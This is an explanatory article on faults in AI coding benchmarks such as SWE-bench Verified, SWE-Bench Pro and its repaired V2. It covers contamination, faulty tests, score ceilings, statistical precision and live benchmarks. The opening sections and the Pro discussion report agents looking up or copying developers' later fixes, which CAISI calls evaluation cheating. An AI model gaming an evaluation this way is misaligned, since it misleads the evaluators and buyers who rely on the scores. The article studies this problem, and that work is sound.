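An engineer whose website fails because of a bug in Django should check whether Django's developers have already fixed it. Installing their fix is usually quicker and safer than writing another one. An agent that does the same for a customer is doing its job well.

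An issue-repair benchmark recreates the point when a project's developers, such as Django's, had the bug report but no fix yet. One participant in the Hacker News discussion wrote that using a later commit would seem "pretty smart". Another answered that developers at work have no "magical commits from the future". A company with a new bug in its private code also has no later commit to consult.

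CAISI's *Background* to its findings defines cheating as going against the evaluator's intent, even if the agent broke no stated rule. An agent that looks up the answer when it has internet access and no instruction against searching may be acting reasonably, but its success doesn't measure its ability to repair code. Internet access also makes comparisons unfair, because an agent that solves the task as intended can score below one that looks up the answer.

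CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. It had found no clear preferred setting in the benchmark's documentation, so it learned of the difference from other evaluators' published logs. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that benchmark makers specify what agents may use, and that evaluators put the rules in the prompt and check the logs for violations. CAISI now runs its own coding evaluations fully offline.

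A benchmark could instead allow searching and measure how well agents find and adapt existing fixes. This would help buyers whose software depends on many open-source libraries, if the benchmark's publishers report what the agents could access alongside the score.

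## Faulty tests and the ceiling they put on scores

An agent that neither remembers a fix nor looks it up can still get the wrong grade, because developers wrote the hidden tests to check one particular fix and to catch later changes that break it, rather than to grade other patches. The developers know the names of their new functions and have often settled the details in a long discussion, so their tests may depend on choices specific to their fix and reject other correct patches. The tests may also skip cases that the developers' code handles, and accept patches that get those cases wrong.

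### Tests that reject correct fixes

Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes, includes a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's structure. In the task pylint-dev__pylint-4551, a user asks for the diagrams to include type hints, which are notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable should hold. The developers' fix added a function named `get_annotation`. The issue text never mentions that name, but the test file imports the function by it. If an agent names its function anything else, the import fails and none of the tests in that file run, so the agent fails the task even if its diagrams are correct.

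The task sympy__sympy-18199 has a different fault, which is that its tests check for fixes the issue text doesn't mention. The text describes only one bug, in `nthroot_mod`, a function that looks for a number whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder. The call `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` fails to return 0, which is a solution because 17 × 17 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 17. The developers' pull request also resolved two other issues and extended the function to divisors that are not prime. The tests cover all three issues, and OpenAI often saw models fix the described bug correctly but fail the tests for the other two.

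OpenAI now calls the Pylint fault an overly strict test and the SymPy fault an underspecified prompt. In its first audit, it called them a narrow test and a wide test, respectively.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In early 2026, OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures on SWE-bench Verified came from the models or from the benchmark. It took the 138 tasks (27.6%) that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a further team rechecked every problem they flagged. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

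- 35.5%, or 49 tasks, had overly strict tests.
- 18.8%, or 26 tasks, had tests for behavior that the description left out.
- 5.1%, or 7 tasks, had other faults.

OpenAI had tried to remove these faults in its 2024 screening. They are easy to miss because a reviewer has to imagine valid solutions that the tests might reject. By 2026, reviewers could use o3's failures to choose which tasks to check.

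The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI chose the tasks for their failures. The other 362 tasks probably have few faults of this kind, because o3 regularly passed them. The faulty tasks therefore make up about this share of the full set:

0.594 × 138 ≈ 82 tasks, and 82 / 500 = 16.4%

If no agent could fairly pass any of the 82 tasks (16.4% of the benchmark), a perfect engineer would score 83.6%. The best published score in February 2026 was 80.9%, 13 or 14 tasks short of that ceiling. On February 23, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same.

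The ceiling of 83.6% rests on an extreme assumption. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", which is not the same as impossible, and o3 may have passed some of them in some of its 64 runs. Let *g* be the share of the faulty tasks that a perfect engineer would pass by fair means, such as a good guess at a function's name. The ceiling is then

83.6% + *g* × 16.4%

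With *g* at one quarter, the ceiling is 87.7%. With *g* at one half, it is 91.8%.

### Scores above the ceiling

Scores soon passed all of these levels. The table combines figures from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 5 (released in July 2026) and a comparison by R&D World (2026). The last column assumes that the model passed all 418 other tasks. If it failed any of those, it must have passed more of the faulty ones than the column shows.

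| Model | Score on Verified | Tasks passed | Faulty tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 404 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 443 | 25 (30%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 469.5 | 51.5 (63%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 475 | 57 (70%) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 477.5 | 59.5 (73%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 480 | 62 (76%) |

Claude Opus 5 thus passed at least three-quarters of the tasks that OpenAI's engineers had found seriously faulty.

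Differences in scoring cannot explain this. Epoch AI omits 16 tasks from its version of the benchmark, but that could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and Anthropic's figures cover all 500 tasks. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, since the scores for Mythos Preview and Opus 5 are averages over five runs.

Better guessing probably explains part of the excess. The name `get_annotation` is an ordinary one, similar to `get_visibility`, which is imported on the same line of the test file. A model that knows Python naming conventions might choose the right name and put the function in the right file. An unusually thorough agent might also notice that `nthroot_mod` has other gaps and fill them. But for guessing to explain the whole excess, Opus 5 would have to guess right on at least 62 of the 82 tasks. That would mean the engineers badly overestimated how hard those tasks are.

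The other main possible explanation is that models pass the faulty tasks from memory. This would fit OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that had seemed almost impossible. Anthropic's screening of Mythos Preview does not resolve the question, because its conclusion is about the model's lead over older Claude models, not how the model passed the faulty tasks. The filter could also easily miss a model that remembers one function name and writes everything else itself.

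The filtered scores do not rule out memorization either. Mythos Preview's resolve rate stayed roughly the same after filtering. But if the filter removed 75 tasks from Verified (15%) and all 75 were faulty, 418 of the remaining 425 tasks would be sound, and a score of 94% would require only about 400 passes. The model could reach that score without passing any faulty tasks. Such a complete overlap between filtered and faulty tasks is unlikely, but the published figures do not exclude it.

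Outsiders cannot check the overlap because they do not know which tasks are faulty. Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its findings without an audit trail. With a list of the 82 faulty tasks, any developer could report separate scores for the faulty and sound tasks. Researchers could estimate the share due to guessing by collecting equally strict tests from pull requests newer than the model and counting how often the model picks the unstated name.

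### SWE-Bench Pro: recommended, then rejected

When OpenAI gave up Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro until better benchmarks were ready, mainly because its probes had found less contamination there. But the tasks in Pro also come from developers' pull requests, so the same faults were likely. The LessWrong page of *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post written the day after the recommendation, includes an outside audit of the whole set. The auditor estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some tests required class names exactly as the developers had written them, which the auditor said measures whether a model can guess what the maintainers had in mind or has memorized it.

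Meanwhile, the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, achieved by Claude Mythos 5. AI developers were already adding warnings to their own results. Ganhotra points to footnotes about memorization in the launch announcements of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

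In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of Pro's public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. It found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five experienced engineers judged each task before seeing the automated analysis, and found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its five-month-old recommendation.

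If 30% of the tasks are broken, one might expect a ceiling of 70%, but Mythos 5 had scored 80.3%. One reason is that some faults make a task easier. OpenAI's list of faults includes misleading prompts, which point the agent toward the wrong behavior, and low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature and so let incomplete fixes pass. A task whose main fault is a weak test does not lower the ceiling. The two reviews disagreed about how many such tasks there are, but they lead to similar ceilings (task counts calculated from the published percentages):

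| | Agent-assisted review | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Weak tests as the main fault | 30 | 69 |
| Other broken tasks | 170 | 180 |
| Ceiling if no agent can pass the others | 76.7% | 75.4% |

Mythos 5 passed 587 tasks, 26 more than the first ceiling allows and 36 more than the second. It must therefore have passed at least 15% to 20% of the other broken tasks. It could have done so through some guessing, memory or copying from the repository's history, so Pro's excess is much easier to explain than Verified's. However, the ceilings may be somewhat too high, because the engineers often found several faults in one task, and a task with weak tests for one requirement can have overly strict tests for another.

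Claude Opus 5's results suggest that faulty tasks held scores down. It scored 79.2% on the original Pro but 99.4% on the repaired version that Dan and colleagues released in October.

### Tests that accept wrong fixes

OpenAI's audits were better suited to finding tasks that are too hard than tasks that are too easy. The Verified audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, and a wrong patch that passes the tests is not counted as a failure. Weak tests may well be common, since most of the original SWE-bench tasks have only one fail-to-pass test.

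In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for weak tests by having GPT-4o write additional tests. They ran each new test on the gold patch and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. If an agent's patch behaved differently from the gold patch, two of the researchers read the code to decide whether the original tests had missed a real error.

One example is a function in Seaborn, a charting library, that had to handle missing data when fitting a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values. In the original test, *x* and *y* are missing from the same rows. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that drops missing values from each column separately and stops with an error if the columns then differ in length. The patch passes the original test but fails when only an *x* value is missing.

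Yu and colleagues found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with tests too weak to catch some wrong patches. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. They also found a fault in the grading software, which reads the log of each test run to determine which tests passed. In one Django task, a log entry ran over two lines, and the software recorded "Regression for #9362" as the name of the test. Such errors affected the test records of 271 Verified tasks, and fixing them exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches.

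Together, the two corrections removed 169 passes and changed 11 of 45 places in the Verified ranking. Individual scores changed little. The leading agent, from Amazon, fell from 55% to 53.6% and into a tie with the runner-up.

A later system found far more errors. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests in two stages:

1. GPT-5 writes new tests from the issue text, the gold patch and the original tests. It loosens tests that depend on incidental details of the gold patch. The system then identifies the code that the patch affects, and GPT-5 adds tests for any lines that the tests have not yet run.
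2. A model writes deliberately wrong patches that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each one is relevant to the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the gold patch. GPT-5 adds tests to catch the wrong patches that still pass, and loosens any test that rejects a patch equivalent to the developers'.

The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 patches by the top 30 agents on Verified, all of which had passed the original tests. The rejected patches were spread over 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent, TRAE with Doubao-Seed, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. Scores fell by an average of 14.56 points, and all 30 agents changed rank. On the same patches, UTBoost's tests rejected only 105.

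The number of errors SWE-ABS finds depends on what counts as an error. In django__django-10973, the developers changed how Django passes a password to the database program PostgreSQL. Their patch first converts the password to text, because the new method accepts only text. The original test uses a password that is already text. SWE-ABS added a test with other kinds of values, such as whole numbers, and 25 patches failed it. Those patches would break for someone who had entered a password as a number. But the paper's summary of the issue asks only for the new method, without mentioning such passwords, so one could also call the added test an unstated requirement. Using the gold patch as the standard can make a weak test too strict.

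The researchers found this problem in their own results. When they inspected all 500 tasks by hand, 53 had new tests that were tied to the gold patch, and they corrected those tests before calculating the main figures. If the 53 tasks are instead excluded from the strengthening, the new tests reject 1,683 patches (15.2%), and the average drop is 11.22 points. The researchers also examined 100 rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, so most rejections in that sample do not appear to be about naming differences. A rejection rate between 15% and 20% is a reasonable reading of the evidence, though the researchers judged their own tests.

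Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. In their conference slides, Yu, Cao and colleagues report that the new tests exposed wrong patches in 97 of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks (64.7%), a larger share than on Verified. The sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, which raises the share somewhat. Agents' scores on it fell by an average of 16.46 points. Weak tests may therefore be much more common in Pro than the 4.1% to 9.4% reported in OpenAI's audit, although the two projects used different standards. OpenAI counted tasks whose main fault was low coverage, while SWE-ABS counted any task where a stronger test caught at least one wrong patch.

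### How the two errors combine

Overly strict tests lower a score and weak tests raise it, so a benchmark can have many faults and still give a plausible result. Let *q* be the share of tasks for which an agent writes a correct patch, *a* the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and *b* the share of wrong patches that they accept. The score is then

*S* = *q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)*b* = *b* + *q*(1 − *a* − *b*)

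Suppose an agent writes correct patches for 70% of the tasks, and the tests reject 10% of correct patches and accept 30% of wrong ones (all invented rates). The agent scores 63% + 9% = 72%, close to the true 70%, but one in eight of its passing patches is wrong. With the same test error rates, a better agent that writes correct patches for 80% of the tasks scores 78%. The scores differ by six points instead of ten, which makes it harder to tell good agents apart.

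Contamination makes these errors affect models unequally. A model that remembers the developers' fix may know the names and unstated requirements that the tests depend on, so the tests reject fewer of its correct patches. In the example, if memory lowers *a* from 10% to zero, the score rises from 72% to 79% even though the model is no better at writing correct code.

A capable model can solve a fair task without having memorized the fix. On a task like pylint-4551, it can write an equally good solution and still fail, while a model that has memorized `get_annotation` passes. A developer that removes benchmark answers from its training data may therefore score lower than a competitor that leaves them in, even if their models are equally capable.

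This advantage matters most near the ceiling. At 80.9%, a system fails about 95 of Verified's 500 tasks, and as many as 82 of those could be faulty. If so, better programming can fix few of the remaining failures, while remembering a few names can still raise the score. This supports OpenAI's argument that the latest gains on Verified reflect exposure to the benchmark more than skill, though better guessing would also raise scores.

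The patches that SWE-ABS rejected provide some evidence against wholesale copying. A faithful copy of the gold patch should pass the SWE-ABS tests, which use that patch as their standard. The 2,184 rejected patches are therefore unlikely to be faithful copies, although the agents may have remembered parts of the developers' fixes. For example, the 25 rejected patches for the database task lack a conversion that the gold patch contains.

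## Saturated benchmarks and their repair

Repairing faulty tasks raises the highest score an agent can fairly reach, but the leading agents may already be able to reach it. When Dan and colleagues released SWE-Bench Pro V2, the best system failed only 4 of its 642 tasks. The repair made the grades more trustworthy but left almost no room to rank the leading agents. The size of the lead needed to show a real difference depends on sampling error.

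### How precise a score is

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of the tasks its makers could have collected, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, when every task is either passed or failed:

SE = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

The standard error of a score is √(*s* × (1 − *s*) / *n*), where *s* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of tasks. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 76.5% to 83.5%.

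If two systems scoring near 80% had each attempted a separate sample of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 1.8 × √2, or about 2.5 points. One system would need a lead of about 5 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The error is smaller when both systems attempt the same tasks. Systems tend to find the same tasks hard, so an unusually hard sample lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. Only the tasks that one system solved and the other failed affect the comparison. If *b* is the number that only system A solved and *c* the number that only system B solved, then

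difference = (*b* − *c*) / *n*, with a standard error of about √(*b* + *c*) / *n*

Dan and colleagues ran the model Kimi K3 on V2 in two scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode. Six tasks were solved only in Pi and 17 only in OpenCode. OpenCode's lead is therefore 11 / 642, or 1.7 points, with a standard error of √23 / 642, or about 0.75 points. The 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 3.2 points, so it excludes zero. Had the two runs used separate samples, the standard error would have been 0.97 points and the interval would have included zero. (This was the only clear difference among six such comparisons for two models, so it may still be luck.)

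Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on SWE-bench Verified and found that the standard error of the difference between two models' scores was usually about the same as that of a single score. By this rule of thumb, a system scoring near 80% needs a lead of about 3.5 points for the difference to be statistically significant. A one-point lead amounts to five tasks and could easily be due to chance.

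Agents also vary from one run to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on Verified ten times in each of two scaffolds, at two temperatures. The best and worst of ten runs with the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent averaged 31.4%, with single runs between 28.8% and 32.4%. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a reported gain of two or three points may be noise if it comes from one run.

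Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but not the error from the choice of tasks. In one of Wang's examples, two versions of a model differed by 1.7 standard errors on Verified. After Wang averaged each version's results over five successive stages of training, the difference was 3.5 standard errors.

### When the top scores meet the ceiling

As scores approach 100%, the standard error shrinks, but so does the largest possible lead. A perfect agent would beat Claude Opus 5 on V2 by four tasks, the ones Opus 5 failed. If two agents were equally good, each task that only one of them solved would be equally likely to favor either agent, so four such tasks would all favor the same agent 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5% of the time. One run on V2 therefore could not show, at the 5% significance level, that even a perfect agent is better than Opus 5.

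Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable but well below the ceiling. After stagnation, scores may spread out again as models improve. Of the 60 text-based benchmarks they studied, 29 showed high or very high saturation. Benchmarks with more tasks tended to be less saturated.

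The test compares the first and fifth models and calculates the standard error as if a benchmark with *n* tasks had only √*n*. V2's 642 tasks would count as about 25, and its top five systems, which score from 95.6% to 99.4%, would be indistinguishable. With all 642 tasks counted, the gap between first and fifth is more than four standard errors, so V2's results are enough to distinguish those two systems, though not the top two. This adjustment keeps very large benchmarks from dominating a survey, but it is too severe for deciding whether two systems differ.

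As scores approach the ceiling, the remaining failures are also more likely to be caused by faulty tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that 25 of 500 tasks are impossible. An agent that solves 60% of the sound tasks fails 190 of them plus the 25 impossible ones, so broken tasks account for 12% of its failures. That share rises to about half for an agent that solves 95% of the sound tasks, and to 84% for one that solves 99%. This is why OpenAI found serious faults in most of the Verified tasks that o3 often failed.

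The last failures on a saturated benchmark can come from real model errors as well as faulty tasks, and telling them apart requires repairing the benchmark. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) corrected parts of 15 benchmarks that were widely considered saturated. In most of them, wrong answer keys and similar errors accounted for more than half of the models' failures, but some of the other failures were real.

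### How engineers repaired SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues first made two rounds of repairs that kept all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. They then looked for remaining faults as follows:

1. **Agents flagged suspect tasks.** One agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and gold patch, without running any code, and a human auditor reviewed the results. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 also attempted every task in two scaffolds each, and a language model judged whether the agent or the task was to blame for each failure. The comparison flagged 161 tasks, and the failed attempts added 39.
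2. **Engineers judged every flag.** Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the work, about two hours per flagged task. If the gold patch adds a behavior and a hidden test checks it, they required the instructions to state that behavior, but not how to program it.
3. **Engineers corrected instructions or discarded tasks.** They did not change a test to match the instructions, because that would change what the benchmark measures. If the fault lay in the tests, they generally discarded the task.
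4. **A second engineer solved each revised task from its text alone.** This engineer had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch. The revision went into the benchmark only if the engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

One repaired task comes from Vuls, a program that scans computers for security flaws. The agent has to make Vuls list the applications installed on a Mac. In one hidden test, Vuls cannot read the name of an application in a folder called `Sample.app`, and must report it as `Sample` to pass. The developers' code removes the ending ".app", but the original instructions did not mention this step and required names to be preserved exactly. Two of the four agent setups reported `Sample.app` and failed. The revised instructions specify the folder's name without ".app". No setup had solved the original task, but all five systems that Dan and colleagues tried on the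 revised one solved it.

Other repairs changed how a patch was graded without changing the task. In a task from the project Flipt, every correct solution edits a sample configuration file that the hidden tests also edit. The old grading software could not combine the two edits, so it failed the agent. The new software restores the original file before it adds the tests. Problems of this kind had caused 44 runs by Opus 5 and another model, GLM-5.3, to fail.

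A final review of the whole set brought the totals to 391 repaired and 89 discarded tasks:

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or test environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests check something the instructions do not state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 |
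| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 480 tasks in the table, 66% of the benchmark, were not necessarily all broken. For 223 of them, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, often to run just the relevant tests instead of the project's full test suite. The 200 tasks flagged in the last round (27%) are closer to OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of tasks were broken.

The repair did much less about weak tests. The engineers discarded 33 tasks because their tests were too weak and strengthened one test, whereas Yu, Cao and colleagues, using a stricter standard, had caught wrong patches in 97 of the 150 Pro tasks they sampled. V2 probably still accepts some wrong fixes, and it is more reliable at accepting correct patches than at rejecting wrong ones.

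### The scores and the hard set

Dan and colleagues tested eleven systems under their locked protocol, with the network closed:

| System | Scaffold | Hard set (51 tasks) | All 642 tasks | 95% interval for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 98.0% | 99.4% | 98.4–99.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 92.2% | 99.1% | 98.0–99.6% |
| Kimi K3 | mini-swe-agent | 88.2% | 97.5% | 96.0–98.5% |
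| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 90.2% | 96.9% | 95.2–98.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | mini-swe-agent | 84.3% | 95.6% | 93.8–97.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 82.4% | 95.5% | 93.6–96.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-swe-agent | 58.8% | 94.9% | 92.9–96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 88.2% | 93.2% | 91.4–94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 86.3% | 92.4% | 90.1–94.2% |
| Inkling | mini-swe-agent | 56.9% | 89.9% | 87.3–92.0% |
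| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-swe-agent | 52.9% | 87.2% | 84.4–89.6% |

Each of the 642 tasks was solved by at least one system, so none is impossible. Some failures were due to the 50-minute time limit. Gemini reached the limit in 78 runs. Its unfinished work passed in 65 of them, and the other 13 make up more than a third of its 33 failures.

Scores vary much more widely on the hard set, from 52.9% to 98.0%, but the way Dan and colleagues chose its tasks may have favored some models. A task qualified if at least two of five model families failed it. If Gemini and Inkling were among the five, for example, any task that both failed would qualify even if the other three families solved it easily. Including such tasks would put Gemini and Inkling at a disadvantage.

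The scores fit this concern. GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling each solved about 93% of the 591 tasks outside the hard set, but Terra solved 44 of the hard tasks and Inkling only 29. Gemini did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra outside the hard set but solved only 30 hard tasks, while Astra solved 46. The hard tasks may require a skill that Gemini and Inkling lack, or the selection may have picked out those models' particular weaknesses. Researchers could test this by selecting hard tasks using one group of models and comparing only models outside that group.

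The hard set also has only 51 tasks, so a score of 88% has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the set does not separate the top four systems. They also edited the instructions of 39 tasks after choosing them, so poor instructions may have caused some of the failures that made tasks look hard.

Repairing a benchmark reduces the advantage of remembering the developers' fix only when the instructions now state a requirement that a model could previously have known only from memory. On tasks that were already fair, memory helps as much as before, so it may still account for part of the 99.4%.

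### Faults that only strong agents expose

The 39 tasks that were found only through failed attempts are an example of a wider problem. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark in which an agent has to run the code behind a scientific paper and report one of its results. After agents had nearly reached the top score, the researchers used a language model to search the agents' run records for suspicious passes and failures, then checked the findings by hand.

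Of the 45 tasks, 15 had errors, such as a wrong answer key or a dataset that was no longer online. In 20 tasks, including four of those 15, an agent could get the answer without reproducing the result. The answer to one question was the label of the blue line in a chart, which an agent could guess from the order in which the plotting software assigns colors.

Weaker agents had seldom revealed these faults because they often failed while installing the software. In one task, the benchmark's makers had run the code three times and got the same answer each time. Several strong agents later gave different answers without any visible mistake. Nadgir and colleagues ran the code twice more and found that its result varied.

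CORE-Bench v1.1 removed 16 of the original tasks, edited 15 and added 10, for a total of 39. It was still saturated, with the best agent solving every task and several others missing only one. Agents also did well on a separate set of 19 tasks, mostly from fields the original had not covered, and two of the twelve agents solved them all. The set is small, but this is some evidence that the high scores reflected a general skill. The V2 repair had no comparable test on new material.

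Nadgir and colleagues criticize replacing a benchmark with a harder one as soon as it saturates, because researchers then abandon the old benchmark just when agents have become strong enough to expose its faults. The replacement may have similar faults that agents are not yet strong enough to expose.

### What a saturated benchmark can still measure

Dan and colleagues argue that V2 remains useful for systems below the top. Many buyers use cheaper models or ones they can run themselves, and the full set separates these models clearly. Inkling, for example, solved 91.6% of the tasks in the OpenCode scaffold but 84.1% in Pi, a gap far too large to be chance. Memorization is less of a concern here because both scaffolds ran the same model. It matters more when a buyer compares two models, since one may have seen more of the answers.

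Systems with similar scores can differ greatly in token use and cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, where it scored 1.6 points higher, a difference that may be due to chance. On CORE-Bench v1.1, Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex matched the 97.4% score of GPT-5.4 at high effort and cost about 60% less. Memorization can also distort comparisons of token use and cost between models, because an agent that recalls a fix may spend less time looking for the bug.

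The case for regression testing is stronger. A regression test checks whether a new version of a product still does what the old one did. If every recent system solves a task and an updated agent fails it, the update may have broken something. In 13 of Dan and colleagues' runs, the scaffold and the grader used different versions of Node, which runs JavaScript. The agents rebuilt part of the project with the scaffold's version, and the grader crashed. A developer would want to know about such a fault even if the model remembered the task.

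None of these uses helps a buyer choose between the two leading models for harder work or helps a safety team find the limits of what those models can do.

### Why versions need numbers

Claude Opus 5 scored about 20 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro V2 than on the original. Readers who see both scores under the same name might mistake the gain for progress, although the model is the same. The difference also does not isolate the effect of the repaired tasks, because V2 has stricter rules on network access and grading. These rules can lower scores, which may partly offset the effect of the repairs.

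Scores can also depend on how many tasks are run and which version of the scaffold is used. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, while later Anthropic models attempted all 500. A system that solves 357 tasks scores 74.8% out of 477 but 71.4% out of 500. The scaffold's version can matter even more. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy on CORE-Bench v1.1 was about 40% higher with one version of Codex than with a later one.

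A new version of a benchmark can also change how models rank. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports scores for six models on two versions of the company's coding benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 led on both, with 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on the harder version 2.0. The model SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, and from third place to last. The models lost such different amounts that no fixed correction could convert old scores into new ones.

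Researchers who used an old version of a benchmark can check how much of their work the changes affect. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) built test problems from 80 tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro. Nine of these are missing from V2. For 68 of the other 71, the old gold patch gets the same result on the old and new tests. The paper reports results for the two versions separately.

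Dan and colleagues recommend that maintainers number each version and publish the grade of every task, so that others can recalculate scores on the tasks two versions share. If only the grading software has changed, as in the Flipt task, researchers can regrade saved patches. If the instructions have changed, they have to rerun the old model, because an agent told to remove ".app" might have written a different patch.

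## Tasks newer than the model

Repairing a benchmark makes its grading fairer, but its answers remain public. Evaluators can avoid most contamination by testing a model on issues reported after its developer stopped collecting training data. Live benchmarks supply such issues by regularly adding new tasks.

### The cutoff rule

A task counts for a model only if both the issue and its fix appeared after the model's training cutoff. Checking only the fix's date is not enough, because the bug report may contain the solution. In a report about Django usernames, Grosse proposed a working pattern before the developers merged their own. A model with a cutoff between those two dates could have learned the answer from the report.

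A comparison of two models can use only tasks newer than both models' training cutoffs. Suppose a live benchmark adds 50 tasks a month, model A's training data ends on January 31 and model B's on June 30, and an evaluator tests both models at the end of August. Model A has seven months of eligible tasks (350), but model B has only two (100), so the comparison has to use those 100.

With 100 tasks and a resolve rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. A small lead would be hard to detect, even though both models attempt the same tasks. If the models get different results on 20 of the 100 tasks, the better one must solve 15 of those 20, a 10-point lead, for the difference to be statistically significant. Halving the standard error would take 400 tasks, or six more months of collection. By then, both developers may have released newer models with later cutoffs.

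The rule also favors bugs that developers fix quickly. All of model B's 100 tasks come from issues that were reported and fixed within the same two months, so they exclude bugs that took longer to understand and fix.

### From contest problems to GitHub issues

In coding, this approach goes back to LiveCodeBench, a 2024 benchmark of programming-contest problems. According to Codesota, a site that tracks AI benchmarks, LiveCodeBench collects new problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records their dates. Evaluators can then leave out any problem older than a model's training cutoff.

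Contest problems suit this method well because each has a publication date and a self-contained description, and can be solved with a short program. Testing a model on a GitHub issue requires a working copy of the entire project as it stood before the fix. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes setting up these copies as the most laborious step in making an issue-repair benchmark. Setting them up for SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks took more than 200 hours of human work.

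A benchmark that needs new tasks every month can't easily depend on that much manual work. Two projects from May 2025 therefore used language models to do that work: Microsoft's SWE-bench-Live, by Zhang and colleagues, and SWE-rebench, from the cloud computing company Nebius.

### How the automatic collection works

**Finding issues.** *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) used GitHub Archive, a daily record of public activity on GitHub, to gather about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues. These came from more than 30,000 repositories written mainly in Python. It kept the roughly 153,400 that maintainers had merged and that resolved a single issue, changed the tests and affected no more than 15 files. Zhang and colleagues searched 2,609 better-known Python repositories, each with an open-source license, more than 200 issues and pull requests, and over 1,000 stars, which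 GitHub users give to projects they like. They took only issues from January 2024 onward.

**Building environments.** For SWE-rebench, a language model reads files such as the installation guide and writes an installation recipe, usually one for each version of the software. If a recipe fails, the model revises it using the error messages. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. SWE-bench-Live uses an agent, RepoLaunch, which sets up each task separately by running commands, reading the output and trying again until the project's tests run. Installers normally fetch the newest version of every library, which may not work with older code, so RepoLaunch limits the installer to versions that existed at the date of the code.

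Both projects validate their tests by running them before and after applying the gold patch, as SWE-bench did. Zhang and colleagues repeat these runs and drop any task whose results vary.

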